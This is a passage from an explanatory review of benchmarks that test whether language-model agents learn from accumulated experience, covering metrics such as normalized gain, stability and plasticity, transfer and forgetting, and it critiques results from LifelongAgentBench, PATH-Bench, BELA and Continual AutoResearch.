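Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the best normalized gain, 25.4%, and no dedicated memory system did better. Mem0 matched full history in both gain and cost, while ACE had less than half the gain of full history with the same model at more than three times the cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but these results support that only for ACE. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a slightly higher gain than full history, though the difference could be chance.

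The best system's normalized gain also varies widely by domain. Calculated from the published totals, it is 71% in sales forecasting, 23 to 25% in databases, radio monitoring and software repair, 7% in the disease studies and 3% in poker. Sales forecasting alone accounts for almost half of the 25.4% average.

In poker, experience often hurt performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard bet) over 120 hands without memory but only 115 with its notepad. The opponents change during the run, so notes about an opponent who never folds could lead to losses against one who folds easily.

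The confidence intervals for gain are probably too narrow. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty in that single run. In the disease studies, where the maximum score is 3.24, GPT-5.4 without memory scored from 0.38 to 1.38 across five harnesses. The harnesses may explain some of this variation, but a difference that large in one domain can change a system's average gain by several points, so the top few gains in the table are too close to rank.

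Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. Each run consists of blocks of similar tasks, such as the database questions before and after the migration. "Stability" is the part of the gain from the first task in each block, where the agent can draw only on older experience. "Plasticity" is the part from all the other tasks, where it has had recent feedback. If $B$ is the set of first tasks among $N$ tasks in total, then

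$$\text{stability} = \frac{|B|}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{stateful}_B - \text{stateless}_B}{\text{maximum} - \text{stateless}}$$

and plasticity is the same expression for the remaining tasks, so the two add up to the normalized gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability. The agents with full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity, while ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability.

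A low stability figure does not show that an agent is forgetting, because only 2 of the 40 database questions count towards stability. One of them is the first question, when the agent has nothing to remember. If an agent gained equally on every later question, nearly all of its total gain would count as plasticity.

One published failure is an example of poor stability. In a sales run, the agent learned that its last forecast for bed frames in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When that turned out too low, it predicted growth from 321 to 580 within four years. The true growth rate never changes in this domain, but the agent kept following the latest result despite having years of feedback.

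### Transfer and forgetting

Gain measures the total effect of experience. To find out which experience helped with which tasks, researchers can test the agent on everything after each stage of learning. Suppose the shop's agent learns about headphones, then kettles, then cameras. After each stage, the owner freezes its memory and tests it on all three, with these imaginary scores:

| After learning about | Headphones | Kettles | Cameras |
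|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Headphones | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Kettles | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cameras | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Forward transfer is the improvement on a topic before the agent has studied it. The agent's scores on kettles and cameras had each risen from 0.40 to 0.50 by the time it reached those topics, so forward transfer averages 0.10.

Backward transfer is the change in an agent's score on an earlier topic caused by later learning. The headphones score fell from 0.70 to 0.55 and the kettles score rose from 0.75 to 0.80, so the average backward transfer is −0.05. Forgetting counts only the losses, which are 0.15 for headphones and 0 for kettles, so the average is 0.075. Many researchers report forgetting as well because an agent that forgets one topic and improves on another can have a backward transfer of zero.

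*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each change by the earlier score, so in the shop, headphones would count as −21% and kettles as +7%. This gives extra weight to tasks an agent was bad at, because a drop from 10% to 5% counts as −50% while a drop from 80% to 75% counts as −6%.

Qiu and colleagues tested memory methods with three models on sequences of tasks from ten environments, ranging from household chores to web browsing. Synapse, which retrieves records of past attempts, had an average backward transfer of −0.6% to −7.0%, depending on the model. AutoSkill, which turns successful attempts into written skills, did worse, at −6.2% to −9.1%. Their own method, LifeMem, which groups attempts by workflow before writing skills, had a positive backward transfer of 3.1% to 6.7%.

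### LifelongAgentBench: replaying past successes

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to test this kind of learning. It has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks that query a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The agent does them in a fixed order. Tasks overlap in the skills they need, such as sorting by several columns, so a solution to one can help with another.

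The harness gives the agent a very simple memory by putting its most recent successful attempts into its context. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of attempts included, and a run with none is stateless. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these scores are of historical interest.

| Success rate | No past successes | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
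| Databases, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Databases, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | Out of memory |
| Operating systems, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The smaller Llama model has a normalized gain of 73% on databases, far above the best average of 25.4% in Continual Learning Bench. But a Qwen model of similar size scored 0.74 with no examples, and a single example doubled Llama's score. Llama probably learned mostly how to format its actions, which the Qwen model could already do. The headroom criterion is meant to prevent this problem by requiring tasks to leave room for real learning, which means that even a strong model must start without the necessary knowledge.

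Adding more experience also stopped helping fairly soon outside databases. Operating-system attempts are long, and giving the agent 64 of them barely improved its results over giving it none. To shorten the input, Zheng and colleagues split the past successes into small groups, ran the model once with each group, and took a vote. With 16 examples in 16 groups, the small Llama model's success on databases rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the average input shrank from about 17,900 tokens to 2,900, but the harness has to make 16 calls instead of one. The 0.61 baseline also differs from the 0.75 in the table for the same model and number of examples, so small differences in these results mean little.

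### PATH-Bench: the same tasks in another order

LifelongAgentBench fixes the order of its tasks so that every agent accumulates the same experience, but a different order might have produced a different winner. To check this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 50 LifelongAgentBench tasks in two orders in *PATH-Bench*. Clin, an agent that saves rules about cause and effect, had the highest average performance in one order and the lowest in the other. Two orders are too few to show how common such reversals are, but the result casts doubt on rankings based on a single order.

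PATH-Bench controls the order of its 240 tasks, half of which come from a coding benchmark and half from a tool-use benchmark. To find out how tasks affect each other, the researchers gave three models one task as a worked example and measured whether performance on another task rose or fell. If at least two models agreed, the first task counted as helpful, neutral or interfering for the second.

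Retesting 100 tasks after every stage would take about 10,000 tests. PATH-Bench instead repeats a single "probe" task throughout the run:

1. The agent attempts the probe with an empty memory, for the score $p_{\text{cold}}$.
2. It works through five helpful tasks.
3. It attempts the probe again, for the score $p_{\text{warm}}$.
4. It works through 100 more tasks, 70% of them either helpful or interfering, and attempts the probe again after every 6 to 12 of them.

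The probe itself never updates the agent's memory. If $p_i$ is the score on a later probe, the three measures are averages over all the later probes:

$$\text{forward} = \overline{p_i - p_{\text{cold}}}, \quad \text{backward} = \overline{\max(0,\, p_i - p_{\text{warm}})}, \quad \text{forgetting} = \overline{\max(0,\, p_{\text{warm}} - p_i)}$$

Backward transfer can't be negative here, unlike in the shop example. Chance also raises both backward transfer and forgetting. If every run counts separately, an agent that passes each probe at random 70% of the time would show 21 points of each without learning or forgetting anything. The difference between the two is a safer measure, because chance raises both equally.

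All eight agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows results, in percentage points, for four of them on coding tasks after mostly interfering histories. The second column is calculated from the other three.

| Agent | Gain from the five helpful tasks | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 (retrieves similar past attempts) | +20.0 | +5.1 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
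| HippoRAG-v2 (retrieves through a graph) | +17.2 | +7.0 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| AutoSkill (writes skills) | +7.2 | +6.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| AWM (writes workflows) | −1.2 | −8.4 | 5.4 | 12.5 |

BGE-M3 had both the largest gain and the largest loss. Five helpful tasks raised its probe score by 20 points, and the interfering tasks then removed about 15 of them, leaving it above its cold-start score. AutoSkill gained less but kept nearly all of it, so on average the two agents' later scores exceeded their starting scores by similar amounts. AutoSkill's good retention here contrasts with its poor backward transfer in LifeMem, which suggests that forgetting depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the memory system.

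Accumulated experience often didn't help overall. On the coding tasks, after both kinds of history, four of the eight agents performed worse on average than the model without memory. On the tool-use tasks, three other agents did.

In a shorter experiment, Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave agents five tasks before a second probe and five more before a third, and varied whether each group of tasks was helpful or interfering. The most recent group had the largest effect. Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed interfering ones, and five lost part of their gains when the order was reversed.

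Tasks labeled as interfering still improved performance on the next probe for four agents. The labels came from showing a bare model one worked example. An agent that rewrites its experience as rules or skills may learn something useful from a task whose raw example would only distract the bare model.

The researchers then added a filter that compares each retrieved memory with the current task and keeps it, shortens it to general advice or drops it. Forgetting fell in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and history. Dropping every memory would also prevent forgetting, but forward transfer rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, so the filter seems to have let useful memories through. However, it lowered AutoSkill's average performance on coding by 2 to 3 points.

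### Learning what customers want

*Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent acting as a shop assistant can learn which questions to ask. Its benchmark, BELA, has 71,000 Amazon products in about 2,000 categories. In each session, the agent questions a simulated customer, recommends one product from a category and hears what the customer thinks of it. Two language models have scored every product from 0 to 100 for that customer, and the agent's regret is the best product's score minus the score of the one it recommended.

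BELA can change the customer, the product category, or both between sessions. The main test keeps the same customer for ten sessions. Someone who wants natural materials in garden lights may well want them in furniture too, so an agent that learns this preference early should need fewer questions and make better recommendations later.

None of the three main models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, improved from session to session over 40 repetitions, and the tenth session went no better than the first. They did beat simple baselines such as recommending the most popular product, and GPT-5.4's recommendations improved as it asked more questions within a session. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was tested on learning across different customers, and it didn't improve either.

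BELA has no stateless runs, so a flat line could hide learning if later sessions were harder. With 40 repetitions, that seems unlikely. A more serious objection is that the sessions might contain nothing worth carrying over. To answer it, Yang, Yen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on each session, picked one run with good questions and used it as the history for the next session. In these ten sequences, both regret and the number of questions fell from session to session. They selected a run at every session, including the first, so selection alone shouldn't produce a steady decline.

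In one of these sequences, the agent first asked whether the customer wanted solar-powered or low-voltage lights. By the tenth session it was only confirming a preference for natural, sustainable materials. The useful information was evidently available, but the agents rarely asked for it. This may be partly because they are instructed to find the best product for this user with as few questions as possible. A question about the customer's general values adds to the number of questions in the current session and helps mainly in later sessions, which the instructions give the agent no reason to consider.

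### Continual AutoResearch: sooner but seldom better

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a series of small research projects. The agent has 30 minutes per project to build a prediction model or find a formula that fits data. The projects come in nine families of three to five, such as forecasts for several traffic networks. The datasets have neutral names so that agents don't recognise them. The agent either continues the same session with all its old files (stateful runs) or starts each project from scratch (stateless runs).

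Qin and colleagues calculate three gains for each project. One compares the first valid solutions and another compares the final ones. The third compares the speed of the search, using the average over the whole time budget $T$ of the best score so far:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\text{best score by time } t)\; dt$$

The score is zero until the agent submits something valid. The table leaves out the first project in each family, where the agent has no experience to use yet. All figures are points on a 100-point scale.

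| Agent | Final score, stateless | Gain in final score | Gain in first solution | Gain in search speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |

Experience made all five agents faster, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final results. A quarter of the way through the time budget, the stateful agents led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

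Most of the gain in speed comes from submitting a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took an average of 9.5 minutes to reach its first valid solution with experience and 18.7 minutes without. For a solution that scores about 73, arriving 9.2 minutes earlier adds about 22 points, roughly the whole gain. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at the first valid solution, Kimi K3's gain fell to 1.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 6.6, while the other three models' gains were close to zero. The agents seem to have saved time by reusing code and working procedures, but not to have become better at research.

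Claude Sonnet 4.6's better final results also come mainly from two kinds of project. Gains of 41 points in formula finding and 18.5 in energy forecasting account for 6.6 points of its 7.6-point overall gain. Almost every comparison rests on a single pair of runs. The researchers repeated only GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and its gain in search speed varied by up to 7 points, more than the 6.1-point gain in the table. The large gains for Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are therefore more convincing than the small ones.

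To separate lessons from leftover code, Qin and colleagues also ran the energy forecasts with a fresh session each time, carrying over only written "insight cards". As a placebo, some runs received cards from an unrelated family. Compared with the placebo, relevant cards improved the first solutions of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points but slowed their search. They made Claude Sonnet 4.6's first solution worse but its search much faster. This test covers one family of five projects, so it is weak evidence of which effect is typical. In some runs, very specific cards kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 working on a weaker type of model than it might otherwise have chosen.

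The value of experience also depends on how much time the agent has. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per project on one family of projects. With more time, experience improved the final score less, because an agent that started from scratch could catch up, but it improved the first solution more, probably because longer projects had given the agent more experience to draw on.
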